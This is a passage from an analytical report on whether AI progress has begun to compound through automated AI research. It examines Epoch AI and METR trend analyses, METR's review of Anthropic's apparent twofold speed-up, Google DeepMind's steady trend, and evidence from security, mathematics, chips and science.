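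| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Logarithmic rise in effort needed per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.18 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 0.15 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 0.13 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 0.07 | 3.2-fold |

Even a genuine fourfold rise in research effort would have been enough on the fastest estimate, but a twelvefold rise would not have been enough on the slowest. There may also be an error in the other direction. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's rapid increase in the use of coding agents suggests, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

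Cunningham and colleagues make a separate estimate that doesn't use self-reports. They suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much to a company as running 15 to 30% more copies of its current AI. How much this helps research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. At 30%, the company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even spending all of it would fall slightly short.

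Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better experiments. Since December 2025, efficiency on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, a rise of 0.151 per point in its natural logarithm. Suppose a fully automated company splits its budget equally between running AI researchers and running experiments, and one ECI point is worth 25% more copies. Total effort then rises by half of 0.25 plus half of 0.151, or 0.20 per point, which is above the threshold of 0.154. If a third of the budget goes to human researchers and the rest is split equally, the total is 0.13, below the threshold.

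This calculation assumes that efficiency would improve as quickly in full-scale research as it did on small tasks with clear scores. It also leaves out the choice of research problems, which TasteVal doesn't test. But it shows that a loop could cross the threshold because people's share of the budget shrank, without any jump in what the models can do.

Trials with teams could measure the rise per ECI point directly, and a company would need far fewer projects if it compared models that are far apart on the index. Suppose project times typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. To tell a rise of 9% per point from one of 15%, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the company would need about 870 projects on each model if the models were one point apart, but only about 24 if they were six points apart.

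## Is the pace of AI progress itself rising?

If better tools speed up research, a company's models should improve faster each year, and so should their test scores. Scores are easier to study than teams, since anyone can plot published results against release dates, but they are harder to interpret. A trend can turn upward for reasons unrelated to compounding, and noise can hide a real acceleration for years.

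### A jump, a new slope and a bend

Suppose a company's best model has been gaining 15 points a year on an index like the ECI, where steady progress appears as a straight line. An unusually large training run might add 15 points at once, after which progress returns to 15 points a year. A new training method might permanently double the pace to 30 points a year. Or the pace might grow by 50% every year. The table shows the points gained since the change in each case.

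| Years since the change | Old trend | Jump | New slope | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 88 |
| 4 | 60 | 75 | 120 | 150 |

After one year, the jump and the new slope give the same score, and the bend is barely above the old trend. The jump's apparent speed-up then fades from twice the old pace over the first year to 1.25 times over all four, while the new slope stays at twice the old pace. Only the bend keeps speeding up, gaining 62 points in its fourth year, more than four times the old rate.

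Self-sustaining acceleration would bend the trend line upward, so that it kept getting steeper. A jump or a shift to a new, constant slope fits a one-time gain better, although what looks like a new slope could be the early part of a bend. A bend wouldn't prove compounding, because ever faster growth in staff and chips could also produce one.

### Straight lines against curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for these patterns by fitting eight shapes to past scores. One was a single straight line, some were made of two straight lines, and the rest were smooth curves that bend more or less sharply. The most extreme was a hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t), whose second term doubles each time the time left until the date t₀ halves, so the score becomes infinite on that date.

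More flexible curves have an advantage in fitting past data. A parabola, for example, can always fit at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a parabola with zero curvature. Epoch AI therefore judged each shape by its predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each shape to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time to the fitted data until the end of the record. It also dropped individual data points to check whether this changed which shape performed best.

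Frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company releases every small improvement instead of saving them up for one big launch, a chart gets more points without the technology improving any faster. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI drew a line between successive record-holders and read off a value for each day, and its main conclusions didn't change.

A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in 2024. They started from a higher level than ordinary models and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single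 straight line predicted best.

The pattern that predicted best was a jump followed by a new rate of progress. But on each of the three measures, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast progress was growing. It also chose the dividing line between reasoning models and other models after it was widely known that reasoning models had changed the field. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. WeirdML might show what happened elsewhere, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break.

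The timing of the acceleration is evidence against AI tools as its cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Coding agents could not do much research that year. The likelier cause is that companies had begun to put far more effort into reinforcement learning.

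If growth in reinforcement learning caused the new slope, the slope might not last. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and its growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. For example, a company's total training compute might triple every year while its compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. If reinforcement learning starts at 3% of the total, it reaches 10% after one year and 33% after two, and before the end of the third year it would need more than the whole budget. From then on it can grow only as fast as the total. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found research-related abilities improving rapidly, so either reinforcement learning had not yet reached this limit or something else was driving the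 improvement.

### How long a bend can stay hidden

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tested how soon their method would detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated a set of models that improved steadily until a chosen date and then twice as fast, gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 hypothetical benchmarks, and added noise. Their program used only the scores to estimate each model's ability, find the most likely date for a break, and compare the rates of improvement before and after it.

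With realistic noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations of steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If there is a one-in-five chance that progress really has accelerated, and the method never misses a real case, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

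On real data, the program found a break in April 2024, where the slope rose by a factor of 1.95. This was the largest speed-up on record, but it fell just short of the factor of 2 that the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

Acceleration was also easier to detect in their simulation than it would be at a single company. In the simulation's example settings, 600 models arrived over ten years, and the pace doubled all at once. Compounding would raise the pace more gradually, and one company might release six important models a year.

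To see how much this matters, suppose again that scores rise by 15 points a year and that the pace then starts to grow by 50% a year. Each score has a typical error of 2 points. An analyst fits the curve a + bt + ct² to the scores, where c measures the bend and is zero for a straight line. If n models arrive evenly over T years, and σ is the typical error in a score, then

standard error of c ≈ σ√(180/n) / T²

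Analysts usually want an effect to be about twice its standard error before they take it seriously.

| Years of data | Models | Points a year by the end | Expected c | Standard error of c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 27.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 33.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 41.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

After one year, progress is already 50% faster, but the change is barely visible. The ratio reaches 2 after a little under two years, and by then the pace has more than doubled.

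An abrupt doubling is much easier to spot. The standard error of a slope is about σ√(12/n)/T, so if the old pace is well known, a change from 15 to 30 points a year would be detectable in about six months with six models a year. With sixty models a year, it would take about three months, which is close to the simulated result.

After two years, the analyst can reject a single straight line, but the data would fit a one-time change of pace about as well as a continuing acceleration. A pair of straight lines with a break in the middle would stay within about 0.6 points of the true curve, far less than the error in each score. Telling the two explanations apart would take roughly three years, and by then progress would be 3.4 times as fast as at the start.

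With data on 24 models a year instead of six, the bend would become clear sooner, after about a year and a half. A company has more models to study than outsiders do because it tests versions it never releases. But versions of one model share strengths and flaws, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate models.

Measurement errors have been growing as fewer tests remain difficult for the models. If the typical error were 4 points instead of 2, the wait would be about half a year longer. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that it was so wide because METR has few very long tasks, had to guess how long people would need for many of them, and had almost no tasks left that the model failed. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, more than a year of progress even at the recent rate of tenfold a year.

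### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether one company's progress has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, ending on October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list of what it reviewed, which includes measurements from both main stages of training and the company's forecasts for a future model. But Lorica points out that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

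The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on tasks with clear instructions and answers, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

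The confidence interval covers only the noise that remains after an analyst has chosen how to do the analysis. When METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep and the Anthropic-only estimate of 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to public benchmarks, in which case their scores exaggerate their progress and the Anthropic-only estimate is the better guide. The public evidence can't settle which explanation is right.

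METR was confident that training compute had not simply started growing faster. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for only half, as Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute suggests, the figure is about 1.45.

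Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most important. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR relied on it, but METR also reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) noticed that one of the Anthropic researchers quoted by METR favoured an explanation that appears in the public version only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Two of the eleven quoted researchers mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest cause.

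### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the sale could be the largest ever. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its products are improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic also chose most of the benchmarks in the AECI, supplied the data and decided what METR could publish.

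But Anthropic also had reasons to play down a speed-up. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, so evidence that his own company was speeding up was awkward. Its safety policy also sets a warning threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. Before METR's assessment, the company's public statements had tended to describe a smaller speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up that had not reached twofold. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more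 informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads this assessment as a sign that compounding has begun, and reports that by November Anthropic had told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

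METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR depends on AI companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, but Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The most likely distortion is in what the public can see. Readers have an index that Anthropic chose and a summary of evidence that it withheld, and neither is enough to test METR's explanation against competing explanations.

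### Was Mythos Preview a single jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic measures changes of pace with a slope ratio. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. The ratio depends heavily on which model is chosen. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of about 1.9. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. In that case the second line covered only about two months and ended at Mythos Preview, so one unusual model could have tilted it steeply.

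By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was announced nine days later and scored only 1 point above it, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 is in a smaller class of model, and it came too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building it. The simplest explanation in April was that Anthropic had made a one-time gain by training a bigger model.

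METR's chart added scores for several models that Anthropic had not released, and these continued to climb at the faster pace. This made it harder to believe that progress had jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue for that. The added scores also raised the estimated speed-up from roughly 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

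Rough arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast adds 13 to 14 extra points over a year. A jump of 5.8 points would explain less than half of them, and the rest would still require progress about 1.5 times as fast as before.

dprkay redrew METR's chart with different assumptions and got a similar answer. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the scores quite well. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model, the ratio was 1.69. A jump and a faster pace can therefore both be real, and an analyst who ignores the jump will somewhat overstate the pace.

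The public Opus models have since improved faster than this, at about 35 points a year on dprkay's chart. They can't keep that up for long without overtaking the larger Mythos models, which gain 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been training Opus models on the output of Mythos models, a technique called distillation. That would let the smaller models improve faster than the larger ones, but only until they caught up.

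dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. That would be a bend. But the faster period began in October 2025, which leaves about a year of data, and in the example above a year of data was far too little to distinguish a bend from a new slope. Two of the internal models also share their dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same trained models, so they add little independent evidence.

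After METR's report appeared, another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, offered an explanation without compounding in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models started improving about twice as fast, overtook the others and so set the industry's pace. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor, with a roughly straight trend line before the change and another after it. Each company had sped up once. If AI tools had doubled the pace again on top of the earlier change, the industry should by now be moving at four times its original speed, and it isn't. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

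This reading would also explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included every developer. The baseline period for that estimate started in March 2024, so it included OpenAI's faster progress but, for Anthropic, only the slower progress. The faster baseline makes the latest year look less exceptional. nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's break is visible in the public ECI, so the company's choice of private benchmarks is less likely to have created the break.

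METR and nostalgebraist agree that factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025, but they disagree about why the faster pace has continued. METR credits AI, but its reasons are among the material Anthropic removed. On the public evidence, a late one-time gain from a better training method explains the scores about as well as compounding does, and such a gain has a precedent at another company. In 2027, Anthropic's line should stay straight or flatten if nostalgebraist is right, and steepen if AI tools are driving the faster pace.

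### Google DeepMind's steady trend

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest model, appeared a month before METR's assessment and reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

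Google DeepMind faced the same question about Argon that Anthropic had faced about Mythos Preview, and it concluded that it was seeing a jump. That fits Tadepalli's observation that the company largely caught up with its competitors within about six months. A company that closes a gap so quickly must have improved faster than its rivals for a while, but a large increase in computing power could cause that without a lasting change of pace.

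The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other, because each used its own index and nobody has published scores for both companies' internal models on a common scale. The companies may also differ in how much of their research AI can do. But the comparison weakens one argument for compounding. If having agents write most of a company's code were enough to double its pace of progress, Google DeepMind should have seen that increase.

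A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, sounded more like Anthropic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer internal models than those in the October report. He may also have meant only that AI does a great deal of the work. That is compatible with a steady trend if the extra labour makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Faster releases are also not the same as faster progress, which is why Epoch AI corrected for them.

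The October report is fairly good evidence against a sudden doubling of the pace at Google DeepMind, because a doubling should show up within months. It is much weaker evidence against gradual acceleration. In the example with six models a year, a company whose pace had grown by 50% over the past twelve months would also have reported no significant speed-up.

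## Which sectors would show compounding first

A sector can speed up a great deal by using better AI without its own gains compounding. Suppose an AI company releases a model that is 10% more capable than its last one. Security researchers use it to find 30% more flaws in web browsers, while the company's engineers use it to make model training 2% faster. The security gain is larger, but a safer browser doesn't help anyone find the next flaw. Faster training helps produce the next model, so only the engineers' gain can compound. Detecting compounding therefore requires checking whether a sector's discoveries speed up later ones, as well as measuring how fast it makes them.

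### What an early loop needs

Compounding would probably appear first in a sector that meets four conditions:

- Its output improves the tools that produce it.
- Machines can check results cheaply, so improvements don't pile up in front of human reviewers.
- A trial takes hours instead of months.
- The people who use the tools can change them without waiting for a supplier's next release.

In the reproduction number R_AI, gain comes from output that improves the tools. Closure is higher when output is easy to check and the tools are easy to change. Short trials reduce the delay, so even small gains can add up quickly. Because gain and closure multiply, a sector that lacks either has almost no feedback loop, even if it does well on the other.

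| Sector | Does its output improve its own tools? | Can machines check results cheaply? | How long is a trial? | Can users change the tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Yes | Often, for code and test scores | Hours for a small experiment, months for a new model | Yes, inside AI companies |
| Developer software | Sometimes, since coding tools are software | Partly, with automatic tests | Minutes to hours | The harness, but usually not the model |
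| Cyber security | Rarely | Often, since a working attack proves a flaw | Minutes to days | The harness, but usually not the model |
| Mathematics | Rarely so far | Yes, for formal proofs | Hours to days | Proof software, but usually not the model |
| Chip design | Yes, after a long delay | Partly, by simulation | Hours to simulate, years to build and install | Mostly at large companies |
| Laboratory science | Sometimes, through data and instruments | Rarely | Days to years | Partly |
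| Manufacturing | Sometimes, through machine tools and robots | Partly, by measuring parts | Hours to adjust a process, years to build a factory | Partly |

AI research comes closest to meeting all four, but mainly for people at AI companies. Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, and some companies restrict how outsiders can use them. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at requests "targeting frontier LLM development", including the design of AI chips. A loop could therefore be running inside a company while researchers elsewhere, using the public version of the same model, see much less of it.

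### Software vulnerabilities

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects public records of discoveries in several fields and looks for changes of slope. It highlights January 2026 as the date from which AI's effects might be visible, though METR chose that date for concreteness and did not estimate it from the data. The comparison can show that 2026 was faster than 2025, but not exactly when the change began or how much of it AI caused. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but expects that some mistakes remain.

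The sharpest rise was in vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use to break into a program. The table compares the numbers disclosed in four cases, including cURL and OpenSSL, two small but widely used pieces of internet software.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
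| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The credits probably understate AI's role, because a person who finds a flaw with AI doesn't have to mention it. But people may also have searched harder with older methods because they feared what AI would find. Money is another possible cause, since in April Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws.

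The number of disclosed flaws can rise faster than the danger they pose. METR found that serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck reported 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. That gap may narrow, since attacks often come months or years after a disclosure.

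Cyber security meets the conditions for fast discovery much better than the conditions for a compounding loop. An agent can run an attack and see at once whether it works, but fixing a flaw in Firefox makes Firefox safer without making the agent better at finding flaws. Each fix also leaves one fewer flaw to find, although programmers keep introducing new ones. If models stopped improving, disclosures would probably surge and then decline as agents worked through the flaws they could find.

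Security researchers could create a small self-improvement loop by using agents to improve their search software. To detect it, they would have to use the same model for several months and count the flaws found per dollar in code that nobody had searched before. A rise during that time would come from their own tools. If the count rose only when they switched to a new model, the improvement would come from the model's supplier.

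### Mathematics

METR found a likely but weaker acceleration in mathematics. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also followed several well-known lists of open problems. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians settled just under two a year of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list. In 2026, AI helped settle one problem on that list and half of another, along with the Jacobian conjecture from a separate list. These numbers are too small to establish a trend.

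The problems left by Paul Erdős are more numerous, but their solutions are hard to date. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the main public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, a method the list's keeper warns against. The resulting series rises in 2024, before the suggested breakpoint, and METR could not explain why. It rises again in 2026, when AI systems produced many solutions.

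The results since August leave much less doubt. In October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

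djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. AI was not simply picking off claims that a single counterexample could refute. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

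This acceleration is to 16 times the rate of the best previous year, but a fixed list is a poor guide to future progress because it runs out. At 32 solutions every six months, the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months. The rate of new solutions would then fall to zero even if the models kept improving. Tao (2026) worries about a similar shortage in mathematics generally, because anyone can invent new problems but most of them would teach mathematicians nothing. AI might also help find good problems, which would ease the shortage.

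Mathematics has had little direct effect on its own tools so far. One of OpenAI's results is a theoretically faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation widely used in engineering. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't expect anyone to use the method in practice soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he expects some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understand them. Formal proofs may improve the tools sooner, since later proofs can build on a theorem once it is in Lean.

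Advances in mathematics would probably improve AI models soonest at the AI companies, which can train the next model on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its October results, and an Anthropic employee proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models. A university mathematics department can use such a model once it is available but can't train its successor. The surge in solved problems is therefore strong evidence that models have improved at mathematics, but much weaker evidence that work in mathematics has begun to improve them.

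### Algorithms and software

Faster algorithms can go straight back into AI tools, so a loop should be easier to find here. METR collected records of seven optimisation problems and found no clear acceleration in any of them:

- In nanoGPT, the public contest to train a small language model quickly, AI had made five credited contributions, which together supplied a fairly small share of the progress.
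- In a similar contest to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large by the contest's past standards.
- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no recent increase. Only one change credited a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
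- Gurobi, a program that solves scheduling and planning problems, became about 1.4 times as fast over four yearly releases, the last of which brought only 0.6%.
- There was no acceleration in improved solutions to MIPLIB, a public library of similar problems.
- The record for compressing a fixed portion of Wikipedia had not changed since October 2023.
- The best theoretical limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices had barely moved since 2010, and every improvement was a human proof.

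Some of these records could hardly have shown a change in 2026, because Gurobi's latest release in the data came out in 2025 and years can pass between compression records. But METR still found the result puzzling, because a method published in January 2026 had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems its inventors tried, at trivial cost.

METR suggests four reasons why AI might speed up some fields more than others: how much people spend on AI there, how hard the work is for AI, how much people keep secret, and how good the records are. No single reason fits all the optimisation results. Low spending could explain the Stockfish result but not the nanoGPT one, because people have used a great many tokens on nanoGPT. Secrecy could hide better ways of training language models, but it probably doesn't explain the result for Stockfish, a public chess program. Difficulty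 may explain more, since experts had already spent years tuning several of these programs and had probably made most of the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model would predict small gains in such cases.

Secrecy matters most for AI research. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small helper model that speeds up text generation, and that the resulting improvements raised generation efficiency by more than 15%. The same chips can then run about 15% more agents, some of which can work on the next improvement. A public list of algorithms would not include a gain like this unless the company disclosed it. The lack of acceleration in METR's seven series is therefore good evidence about open contests but weak evidence about the leading companies.

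Developer software can also be used directly to build better developer software, but the 17-fold rise in code that Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub came with only 1.3 times as many releases. Those totals include other software, such as games and websites. To detect a loop in developer software, one could compare projects that build coding tools with other projects whose programmers use the same models. A better model would help both groups, so if the tool builders pulled steadily further ahead, and shared their improvements with each other before releasing them, that would point to a loop of their own. A one-time lead could just mean that they know their own tools well.

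### Chips

AI already helps design the chips that run AI. Google has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange components on its AI chips since 2020, although outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than commercial design software. More recently, the company put a circuit designed by AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, into its next generation of chips. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so within one company, better chips can lead to better models, which can then help design better chips.

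The size of those improvements is much less clear. Google has not published how much faster its AI-designed circuits make a whole chip, or how much sooner the next Gemini arrives as a result. Improving one part of a chip may save very little time, just as the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

Manufacturing also limits how often the loop can run. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and another 18 to manufacture, test and install. If AI halves the design time, the whole process takes 27 months instead of 36, and even with instant design it would still take 18.

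Chip design is an unlikely place to see compounding first, though it could still contribute through the combined loop with software described by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. A rise in the number of AI-designed circuits would show only that engineers had good tools. Evidence of a loop would require each generation of chips to shorten the design time of the next by more than outside improvements in models could explain.

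### Laboratories and factories

In most other sciences, people still have to test ideas with physical experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is an uplift of about 1.2. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

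*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the answers are self-reports. But the shift in bottlenecks is what one would expect if AI mainly helps with desk work.

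Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that pattern in more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast, not a measured speedup.

Faster science might also show up in papers. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, studied twenty years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in arXiv's main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields showed at most a slight acceleration. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Authors who had posted papers before 2020 appeared on more papers each year, but their output was flat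 when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

Brand also had AI agents review 4,800 mathematical proofs from the papers. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, whereas it should have fallen if mathematicians were routinely checking their proofs with AI before posting them. AI checking can strengthen a loop only if people use it, and Brand suspects that many researchers still weren't using the tools this way.

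Brand suggests that the largest effect of language models on open academic research so far may be to increase research about language models. In principle, this is the kind of research most likely to improve the tools. But much of its growth probably comes from researchers moving into a fashionable field, and we can't tell from a count of papers whether any of them made the next model better. Most of his detailed comparisons end in 2025, before the surge in mathematics.

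Laboratories can still improve their own tools. Biologists spent decades working out the shapes of proteins by experiment, and Google DeepMind used the results to train AlphaFold 2 to predict them. Better predictions help biologists choose their next experiments, which provide data for better models. Codreanu and colleagues catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models across the sciences, so many fields have the beginnings of such a loop. Collecting new data is the slow part. James Zou, a Stanford researcher quoted by Hall, says laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and work with animals is much harder to automate.

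Factories could generate their own data more easily, because every part they make is also a trial. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data that make machines more productive. Adding only data or only machines gives finite growth, but adding both can produce runaway growth, because extra machines generate data and the data make it worthwhile to build more machines. A maker of factory robots might eventually have such a loop if its robots learned from their work and also built more robots. This is still theoretical, and each round would be slow because the machines would have to be built and installed.

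### The whole economy

If compounding spread from AI research to other sectors, economic growth should eventually speed up. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposes tests for this and argues that the outcome depends on whether information can replace inputs such as labour, energy and raw materials. If it can't, better computers will eventually make no difference to growth, because the economy will still need inputs that computers can't supply.

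Suppose capital (machines, buildings and software) earns 30% of national income and becomes 10% more effective every year, while the amounts of capital and labour stay fixed. Output grows by 3% a year at first, but later growth depends on how easily capital can replace labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, a value Nordhaus uses in one simulation, capital's share of income rises to 54% after 50 years and growth reaches 5.4%. With an elasticity of 0.5, capital's share falls below 1% over the same period and growth almost stops.

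In the first case, growth speeds up even though innovation doesn't, because the economy relies more and more on the input that is improving fastest. Nordhaus's tests could therefore detect accelerating growth that had nothing to do with AI improving itself.

One test measures how consumers respond to falling prices. Across 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012, people tended to spend a smaller share of their money on things that became relatively cheaper, so rapid progress in those things had less and less effect on overall growth. The other tests concern production. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises six of them.

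| What should happen if runaway growth is approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
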